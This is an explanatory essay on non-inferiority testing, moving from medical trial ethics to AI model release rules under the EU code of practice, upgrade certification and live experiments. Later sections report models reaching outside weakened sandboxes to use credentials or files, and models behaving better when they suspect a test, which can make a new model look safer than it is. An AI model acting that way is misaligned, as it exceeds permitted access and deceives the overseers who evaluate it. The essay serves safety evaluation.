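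Nunn, Meredith and colleagues replied in *The Lancet* with the example of tuberculosis (*The ethics of non-inferiority trials/Authors' reply*, 2008). Existing drugs cure so many patients that improving on them is almost impossible, but a shorter course would help more people finish treatment, expose them to toxic drugs for less time and cost poor countries less. Investigators do not always get the result they want from such trials. Stephen Gillespie, who signed the letter, later led a trial that replaced one of the standard tuberculosis drugs with moxifloxacin. The new treatment failed 7 percentage points more often, with an interval from 3 to 11. It did not pass because the interval extended beyond the margin of 6.

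Another reply in the same exchange is directly about harm. Investigators testing a vaccine may require that the relative risk of a serious side effect stay within an acceptable bound, as with rotavirus vaccine and a dangerous folding of the bowel. Nobody expects the vaccine to prevent this side effect, so a superiority test would make no sense. The investigators separately assess the vaccine's benefit, which is protection from rotavirus. In cases like this, a non-inferiority test for harm limits the added risk accepted in exchange for a benefit, and the critics' main objection is much weaker.

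Annoni, Sanchini and Nardini (2013) argue in *The ethics of non-inferiority trials* that a method should not be condemned because companies can misuse it, just as opioid painkillers are not unethical because some people take them for recreation. They add that every trial exposes patients to some risk for the sake of knowledge, so an ethics committee has to weigh that risk against the knowledge in each case. Their arguments are a good answer to a general ban but do not address the complaint about incentives. They also accept that companies sometimes use these trials to develop drugs of no real value to society.

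The two sides now agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, defend trials that trade a small possible loss for other benefits, but not trials whose only purpose is to avoid the risk of failing a superiority test. A European consensus statement, *Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments for Inflammatory Bowel Diseases*, similarly calls a non-inferiority trial unethical if the new therapy is no cheaper, safer or more convenient. Many existing trials are hard to defend by that standard, including most of the nine unjustified cancer trials.

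Bertele', Banzi and colleagues (2019) also complain, with some justification, that sponsors often do not prove the advantages they claim, such as convenience and tolerability. Willems and colleagues disagree with them about the design but found the same weakness in the trial protocols they reviewed, which usually did not aim for full statistical proof of the secondary benefits. The information patients receive before consenting is also poor. In one study of leaflets from 50 antibiotic trials, patients judged that 11 explained the purpose of the trial, and experts in trial methods judged that only one did.

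### Which safeguards help

Registering the margin in advance stops the developer from choosing 2.5 points after seeing an upper limit of 2.4, but the developer can still choose 2.5 points at the start because a wide margin is convenient. Reinaud and colleagues want registries to make the type of design and the margin compulsory fields, since investigators rarely volunteer them. The error rate, the comparator, the main outcome and the rules for excluding results should also be compulsory, because changing any of them can change the conclusion. A full registry also lets outsiders count the studies that were never published.

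Reporting standards help readers notice changes to a trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the latest version of the main checklist for trial reports. Investigators should state whether they were testing superiority or non-inferiority, what they changed after the trial began, whom they included in each analysis, what assumptions they used to set the sample size, what role the funder played and where readers can find the protocol. But CONSORT is only a guide to reporting, so a sponsor could follow every item and still use an indefensible margin.

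Regulators can reject the margin or refuse to accept a switch, but this works only if they see the plan before the results. An agency can also set the margin itself, as the FDA did for diabetes drugs, though companies still chose which patients to enrol and ran the trials.

Flacco and colleagues recommend that non-profit bodies control more of the large trials that compare treatments. This would remove the financial interest in a particular result, which matters most for choices that outsiders can't easily check, such as how carefully investigators look for failures. It would not necessarily make the statistics stricter. Publicly funded trials have used margins as wide as those in company trials, and some publicly funded cancer trials have used looser confidence intervals. Academic investigators may also want their new treatment to succeed.

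Someone other than the sponsor could choose the margin even if the sponsor pays for the study. In *Perspectives of US Adults on Antimicrobial Trials With Noninferiority Designs*, Morlock, Rose and Powers (2023) note that investigators, companies and regulators routinely choose margins, although international guidance says margins should be acceptable to patients. Willems and colleagues suggest asking patients how much extra risk they would accept for the other benefits.

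Their own example shows how carefully someone would have to word the question. They advise a trial of 3,595 heart attack survivors that tests whether patients can do without an implanted defibrillator. About 4.75% of patients with the device die each year. Willems and colleagues describe the trial as accepting an increase of about 0.5 percentage points, but that is the largest increase the investigators could observe for the trial to pass. The margin is a ratio of 1.336, which allows a true increase of up to 1.6 points a year, and a patient who would accept 0.5 points might not accept 1.6.

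Outside parties can have their own interests. Willems and colleagues point out that a very narrow margin in this trial would favour defibrillator manufacturers, because it would be harder to justify going without a defibrillator. A rival asked to set the margin for a competitor's product would have the same reason to make it too strict. Rivals may be more useful as critics of the choice of comparator and outcome, where they can recognise bias.

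An easier safeguard for exclusions is for the developer to have someone decide which trials were invalid without knowing which system was tested or whether it failed. That person might still discard some results, but would be unlikely to pick out exactly four failures of the new system.

The developer can publish the counts from every trial, including the excluded ones, so that readers can apply their own margin. If the comparator was poor or the checks missed half of the failures, readers can't tell from the counts. Someone other than the developer has to examine the systems and the test cases, and ideally run the study again.

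## Applying the test to releases of AI models

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a developer fewer duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable older one, which comes close to a non-inferiority claim. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The rule is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models. Developers must assess each of these models for "systemic risks", which include helping people carry out biological attacks or large cyberattacks, manipulating people on a large scale, and escaping human control.

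The main benefit for the developer is not having to bring in independent outside evaluators before release. It also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies on every systemic risk, the developer can also stop sending the EU's AI Office an updated report every six months. It still has to assess the risks itself and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

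### What Appendix 2 of the Code requires

The Code calls the comparator a "safe reference model". A developer can use a model as the reference for a particular risk if:

- the model went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has the report
- the developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, which the Code takes for granted when the developer built the model itself
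- there are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
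- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

Lower scores count as safer here because a model with less knowledge of how to make weapons can give less help to someone who wants a weapon. The developer must also allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin".

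The developer bears the burden of proof, since the full duties apply unless it can justify the exemption. But two of the conditions depend on what the developer foresees or knows, and a developer that looks less carefully will know of fewer differences. Other parts of the Code limit this problem by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and serious efforts to bring out everything the model can do. Without such efforts, a new model could score below the reference just because nobody prompted it well.

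### What "negligible margin of error" could mean

The benchmark condition has no numerical margin or error rate, and developers could reasonably apply it in at least three ways. They could require the new model's observed score to be no higher than the reference's. They could allow any increase within the measurement error, which is the no-detected-harm rule. Or they could choose a maximum tolerable increase and require the upper confidence limit for the increase to be below it, which is a non-inferiority test.

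Suppose two models take the same benchmark, and on 20% of the questions one is right and the other is wrong. With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √(0.2/200), or about 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 6.2 points. With 2,000 questions, the margin of error is about 2 points. The table shows how often a new model would meet the condition under each reading, with a tolerable increase of 2 points for the non-inferiority test.

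| Reading of the condition | Equally capable model, 200 questions | Equally capable model, 2,000 questions | Model 4 points more capable, 200 questions | Model 4 points more capable, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score no higher | 50% | 50% | 10% | under 0.01% |
| No higher than measurement error allows | 97.5% | 97.5% | 75% | 2% |
| Upper limit below 2 points | 9% | 52% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

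If "margin of error" has its usual statistical meaning, the developer gains by using short benchmarks. The word "negligible" and the separate requirement for a safety margin both count against this reading, since a 6-point margin of error is not negligible. The third reading fits the whole text best, but it needs about 5,200 questions to give an equally capable model a 90% chance of passing. The Code also says that *all* the scores must be no higher. On ten unrelated benchmarks, an equally capable model would score lower on all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts, so developers need to allow some tolerance.

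The tolerance for an increase in capability should depend on the harm people could do with it, not on the precision of the test. Doubling the number of questions in a benchmark would reduce measurement error but would not change how large an increase is acceptable. The provision on minor increases comes closest to a non-inferiority margin because it refers to the effect on risk, but it does not specify how many points would be material.

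There are good reasons not to put a number in the Code itself. A 2-point rise means different things on different benchmarks, and developers replace benchmarks as models master them. If both models answer 99% of the questions correctly, the benchmark can't show that one is much more capable than the other. But the Code could require each developer to state its own margin and error rate before running the benchmarks. The Code's glossary already lists adequate sample sizes and measures of statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

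### Which models can serve as the reference

A developer cannot simply compare each model with the last one it released, because the reference must have completed the full assessment or predate the Code. This should prevent long chains of comparisons. The Code describes the exemptions for similarly safe models as parts of the full assessment that the developer has skipped or reduced. On that reading, a model that used them has not completed the full assessment and cannot be a reference. The wording leaves some doubt, because a similarly safe model also goes through a risk assessment and gets a report, so a developer might argue that it can be the reference for the next model.

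A developer still has some freedom to choose a lenient reference model. The reference model has to be acceptable, but it doesn't have to be the safest one available, and a developer could use different references for different risks. Models released before July 2025 qualify as references without having completed the Code's assessment.

The exemption is of little use for a developer's most powerful new models, which usually score higher than their predecessors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" (METR, 2026). A gain like that would probably exceed a negligible margin. The exemption is better suited to cheaper models and small updates.

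Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 5. In the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests, Anthropic notes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The company had already rated Fable 5's alignment risk, the risk of catastrophic harm from a model's own misbehaviour, as very low. Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties, so Anthropic gave it the same rating.

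A rating based on an older model is only as reliable as the older model's own rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Under the Code, a serious incident involving a reference model is a reason to review the reports of models that rely on it. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the duties it skipped. Meanwhile, the newer model can stay on the market unless the developer has determined that the newer model's risks are unacceptable.

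The wording of Appendix 2 does not seem to have changed in 2026. In September the Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), still offered the original three chapters and no revised version. It listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter alone. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, works to apply the Code consistently and could agree on a margin without a formal revision. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years.

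### A release procedure that keeps the old model by default

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, describe how a developer could use non-inferiority tests to decide whether to release an update. They divide the test cases into categories, such as languages, subjects or groups of customers, because a better average score can hide a serious loss in one of them. The developer sets a tolerance for each category and proceeds as follows:

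1. Keep an exact copy of the old model, and fix the categories, scores, tolerances and error rate.
2. Use one set of data, the development data, to produce and compare possible updates, and choose one.
3. Run the old model and the chosen update on the same new cases, the certification data.
4. Release the update only if it passes a non-inferiority test in every category. Otherwise keep the old model.
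5. Record the result, including failures, and use a further set of data to describe the released model's performance.

A developer may try to repair an update that fails the test, but the repaired version counts as a new attempt and needs either new certification data or a plan, made in advance, for repeated testing. A developer who keeps adjusting the model until it passes on the same cases may only have fitted it to those cases.

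An update is "safe" here if it is not much worse than the old model. Keeping the old model is therefore always allowed and satisfies the statistical guarantee, because its difference from itself is zero. The guarantee does not help if the old model is already dangerous.

### Why categories need no correction and candidates do

Running many tests usually calls for a stricter error rate in each one. But in this procedure, the developer can test every category at the full 5%. Let p₁ to p_K be the p-values for K categories. The update passes only if

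max(p₁, p₂, …, p_K) ≤ 0.05

An unsafe update is worse than the tolerance in at least one category. To be released, it has to pass the test in that category, which happens at most 5% of the time. Additional categories can only give it more chances to fail. The 5% limit holds even if the results in different categories are not independent.

Searching among candidates has the opposite effect. If a developer tests 100 updates and releases any that passes, each unsafe update is another chance for a mistake. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance. The developer released one 97.5% of the time when it tested each at the 5% level, and 3.0% when it divided the 5% by the number of candidates. The simulation assumed that the candidates' results were independent. Real candidates from the same training run would tend to pass or fail together,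 so the danger would be smaller, but dividing the 5% still works.

With 100 candidates, each test has to use an error rate of 0.05%, which takes about 2.4 times as much data for the same power. The developer can avoid needing the extra data by choosing one candidate on the development data and certifying only that one. It can also rank the candidates in advance, test them in that order at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure.

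The main simulation compares release rules for an update that is harmful in one category. The tolerance is a loss of 2 points. The update loses 2.2 points in that category and gains 8 in each of the others. Each category has 512 test cases. The table gives the share of 20,000 simulated studies in which each rule allowed the release.

| Release rule | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
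| No-detected-harm rule | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Observed loss within the tolerance in every category | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Non-inferiority test at 5% in every category | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Non-inferiority test at 5% divided by the number of categories | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse with more categories because it divides its 5% false-alarm rate among them, so an alarm in any one category requires stronger evidence. With 32 categories, the harmful update passed this rule 99.7% of the time and the non-inferiority test 2.6% of the time.

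That contrast is partly due to the choice of example. The update is only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance, so no test could easily distinguish it from an acceptable one, and releasing it would do little more damage than the developer had agreed to accept. But the no-detected-harm rule also performs badly when the harm is larger. Under the same conditions with 32 categories, an update that lost 5 points in one category would pass it about a third of the time and would almost never pass the non-inferiority test.

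### How much data certification needs

The joint test needs no correction for the number of categories, but a good update still has to pass in all of them. The next table, from the same study, gives the chance of releasing an update that is 1 point *better* than the old model in every category.

| Number of categories | 128 cases per category | 512 cases per category | 2,048 cases per category |
|---|---|---|---|
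| 1 | 48% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 32 | under 0.1% | 24% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the results in different categories are unrelated. When all 32 categories shared the same random variation, the chance of release with 512 cases rose from 24% to 96%.

The developer in the earlier examples has an old system that fails 4% of the time. With 2,000 trials of each system, an equally safe new system has a 90% chance of passing in one category. With 32 independent categories, its chance of passing in all of them would be 0.9³², or about 3%. For a 90% chance of passing in all 32, the developer would need about 4,200 trials of each system per category, or roughly 134,000 of each in total. This may be practical for short automated tests, but not when an expert must grade each trial.

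Low power also weakens the guarantee. The test passes at most 5% of the harmful updates that developers propose, but harmful updates can make up more than 5% of those released. Suppose half of all proposed updates are like the harmful one in the simulation and half are like the good one. With 32 categories and 512 cases in each, about 10% of released updates would be harmful, because so few good ones pass. With eight categories, the share would be about 4%.

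Zhang and colleagues also tried the procedure on real data, using small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. The categories were the ten digits, and the tolerance was a loss of 3 percentage points in accuracy. In five runs, they trained the old model further on only the digits 0 to 4, which badly damaged its performance on the other digits, and then blended the old and new versions to produce candidates. In five more, they trained the old model further on all ten digits, which raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, and again tested blends. The procedure kept the old model in all ten runs.

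There were only about 36 certification cases per digit, and the method of calculating the confidence limit assumed as little as possible about how the scores vary, which made it very cautious. It subtracted about 41 points from the observed difference, so a candidate would have had to score about 38 points better than the old model on every digit. That is impossible when the old model is already right more than 90% of the time. Just reducing the 41 points to 3 would take about 6,700 cases per digit.

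A less cautious test would need far fewer cases. If the old and new models differ in correctness on 4% of cases, equally often in each direction, the formula for paired cases gives about 700 cases per digit for a 90% chance of passing on all ten digits. This formula relies on the normal approximation, which the cautious method avoids. The digit runs show only that the procedure falls back on the old model when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues did not test the procedure on a large language model, and their guarantee does not cover categories the developer overlooked or changes in how people use the model after release.

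### Developers' own comparisons

AI developers already publish many comparisons of old and new models, though usually as two rates or a verbal summary. In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The rate was 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, released that June. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the release.

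Whether the first two rates support a claim of "no less safe" depends on the number of scenarios. The table shows what the usual formula gives for several possible numbers, assuming the two models' results are independent.

| Scenarios for each model | Upper limit for Mythos 5.2's rate minus Opus 5.5's, in points | Upper limit for the ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
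| 2,300 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

If Anthropic tested each model on 1,000 scenarios, it could rule out an increase of more than about 1.3 points, but it could not rule out that the new model breaks out 40% more often. If both models faced the same scenarios and shared about half their failures, the upper limit would fall to about 0.9 points. Repeating scenarios helps less than adding new ones. Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios in its behavioural audit of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on that model's system card. For failure rates like these, an audit of that size would put the upper limit between 0.8 and 1.2 points, depending on how similar repeated sessions were.

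The data can't show that Mythos 5.2 is *safer* than Opus 5.5 on this measure unless the test was enormous. Detecting a true difference of 0.2 points with 90% power would take about 160,000 scenarios for each model. News reports emphasised improvement, as in Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Mythos 5.2 is clearly an improvement on Mythos 5, since a fall from 39% to 3.1% would be convincing with only 100 scenarios. The rate for Mythos 5 is also evidence of assay sensitivity, because it shows that the test can distinguish a model that often breaks out from one that rarely does, but it doesn't show that the test could detect a difference of 1 point.

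The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved afterwards far less often than earlier models. A developer could truthfully report a high or a low rate from such a test, depending on which outcome it counted, so it needs to choose the main outcome in advance.

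Simple precautions, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside it up to 96% less often. A developer therefore also has to say whether it is comparing models or complete products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A developer that compared a new model with strong safeguards to an old one with weak safeguards could conclude that the product was no less safe even though the model itself had become more dangerous.

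Another claim is about the safeguards themselves. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic said its safeguards were just as robust. This is a non-inferiority claim with a compensating benefit, which is less inconvenience for legitimate users. The fall in blocks is evidence only of that benefit. To test the safety claim, Anthropic would have to compare how many *harmful* requests get past each version's safeguards. If the old safeguards missed 1% of them and the tolerable increase was 1 percentage point, it would need about 2,100 harmful test requests for each version.

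Verbal summaries are harder to assess. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 calls the model's behaviour in tests "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. The later card for Mythos 5.1 describes that model's results on standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

A mixed set of results like this can still pass a joint non-inferiority test, as long as every loss is within its tolerance. Without tolerances, readers have to decide whether the gains outweigh the losses. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He writes that scores rise a little with each model, and that Anthropic then makes what is ultimately an intuitive judgement about whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. On biological risks, he asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He agrees with most of the decisions, so his objection is mainly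 that outsiders can't tell in advance what evidence would change them.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. If the old and new models suspect this equally often and respond in the same way, both measured rates of unsafe behaviour will be too low, and the comparison will probably understate any difference. If the new model is better at recognising tests, it can look safer than the old one even when it isn't.

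Anthropic's automated audits have examined models' internal workings for signs that awareness of being tested affected their choices. The LessWrong writer cheema discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that this awareness appeared to have shaped one of the model's choices. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

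A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let u be a model's failure rate when it does not suspect a test and a the share of scenarios in which it does. If it never fails when it suspects a test, the observed failure rate is

(1 − a) × u

Suppose the audit figures also applied to the sandbox test. The observed rates of 3.1% and 3.3% would then imply real rates of 3.1/0.57 = 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3/0.64 = 5.2% for Opus 5.5, so the new model would be slightly worse instead of slightly better. With 1,000 scenarios each, the upper limit for the increase would rise from 1.3 to about 2.8 percentage points.

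This calculation illustrates the problem but does not estimate the models' true rates. The audit was a different test, and a model that suspects it is being tested may still fail. It could even fail *more* often, if it concludes that leaving a fake sandbox does no harm. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 says little about whether awareness of being tested makes the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

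With the old model suspecting a test in 36% of scenarios and the new one in 43%, the new model could be about 12% more likely to fail when it doesn't suspect a test and still look equally safe. If those rates were 20% and 80%, it could be four times as likely to fail. Running more scenarios would not correct this.

Comparing the models only on scenarios in which neither suspected a test could mislead. Those scenarios may not be typical, because models probably recognise artificial scenarios more easily than realistic ones. A developer can measure the effect of suspicion more directly by running the same scenarios with and without a statement that they are tests. If the statement does not change either model's behaviour, suspicion is less of a concern, though a model might respond differently to being told than to working it out. Making the scenarios more realistic also helps, as does checking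 the results against behaviour in actual use.

### Experiments on live products

After a new model passes its tests, a developer can release it to a random share of users and keep the old one for the rest. Technology companies constantly run such experiments to find out whether a change increases sales or use. They often add "guardrail" measures to check that the change has not made something else worse. A guardrail can be a non-inferiority test on a measure of harm, such as the share of conversations that users report as dangerous or abusive.

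Sample sizes can be much larger than in laboratory tests. Suppose users report 0.1% of conversations with the old model and the developer wants to rule out a 10% relative increase, or 0.01 percentage points. For 90% power, the developer needs about 2.1 million conversations with each model, which a popular service could collect quickly. Conversations with the same person are not independent, so the developer should assign whole users to one model or the other and account for the correlation within each user's conversations in the analysis.

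Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) at Spotify described a decision rule of this kind in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. A change has to show an improvement on at least one measure of success and pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail. They concluded, as Zhang and colleagues did for categories, that the error rate for each guardrail test needs no correction, but that the experiment has to be larger to keep a good chance of passing them all.

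An online experiment can also understate a difference if the new model handles only some of the conversations in its group. Suppose the product uses the new model only for difficult questions, which make up a fifth of conversations. If the new model gets 10% more reports than the old one on these, and difficult questions are no more likely than others to lead to a report, the increase across the whole group is only 2%. A new model exactly at the margin would then pass about 74% of the time instead of 2.5%. The developer can avoid this by analysing, in both groups, only the conversations that the product would send to the new model.

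Another problem is that checking the results repeatedly can raise the Type I error rate. If the developer checks five times at equal intervals and claims non-inferiority the first time the upper limit falls below the margin, the rate rises from 2.5% to about 7%. Stopping early because of harm does not raise it, so the developer can check for harm every day and still wait until the planned end to claim non-inferiority.

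Experiments with real users also make it harder for a model to behave well only when it is being tested. But they expose people to whatever harm the new model does, so they should follow laboratory tests, not replace them. They also depend on someone noticing the harm and reporting it. A user who receives bad medical advice may not realise it, and one who gets useful help with a cyberattack has no reason to report it. A developer cannot rely on counting incidents among its users for the systemic risks in the EU's Code, because a single incident could be catastrophic.
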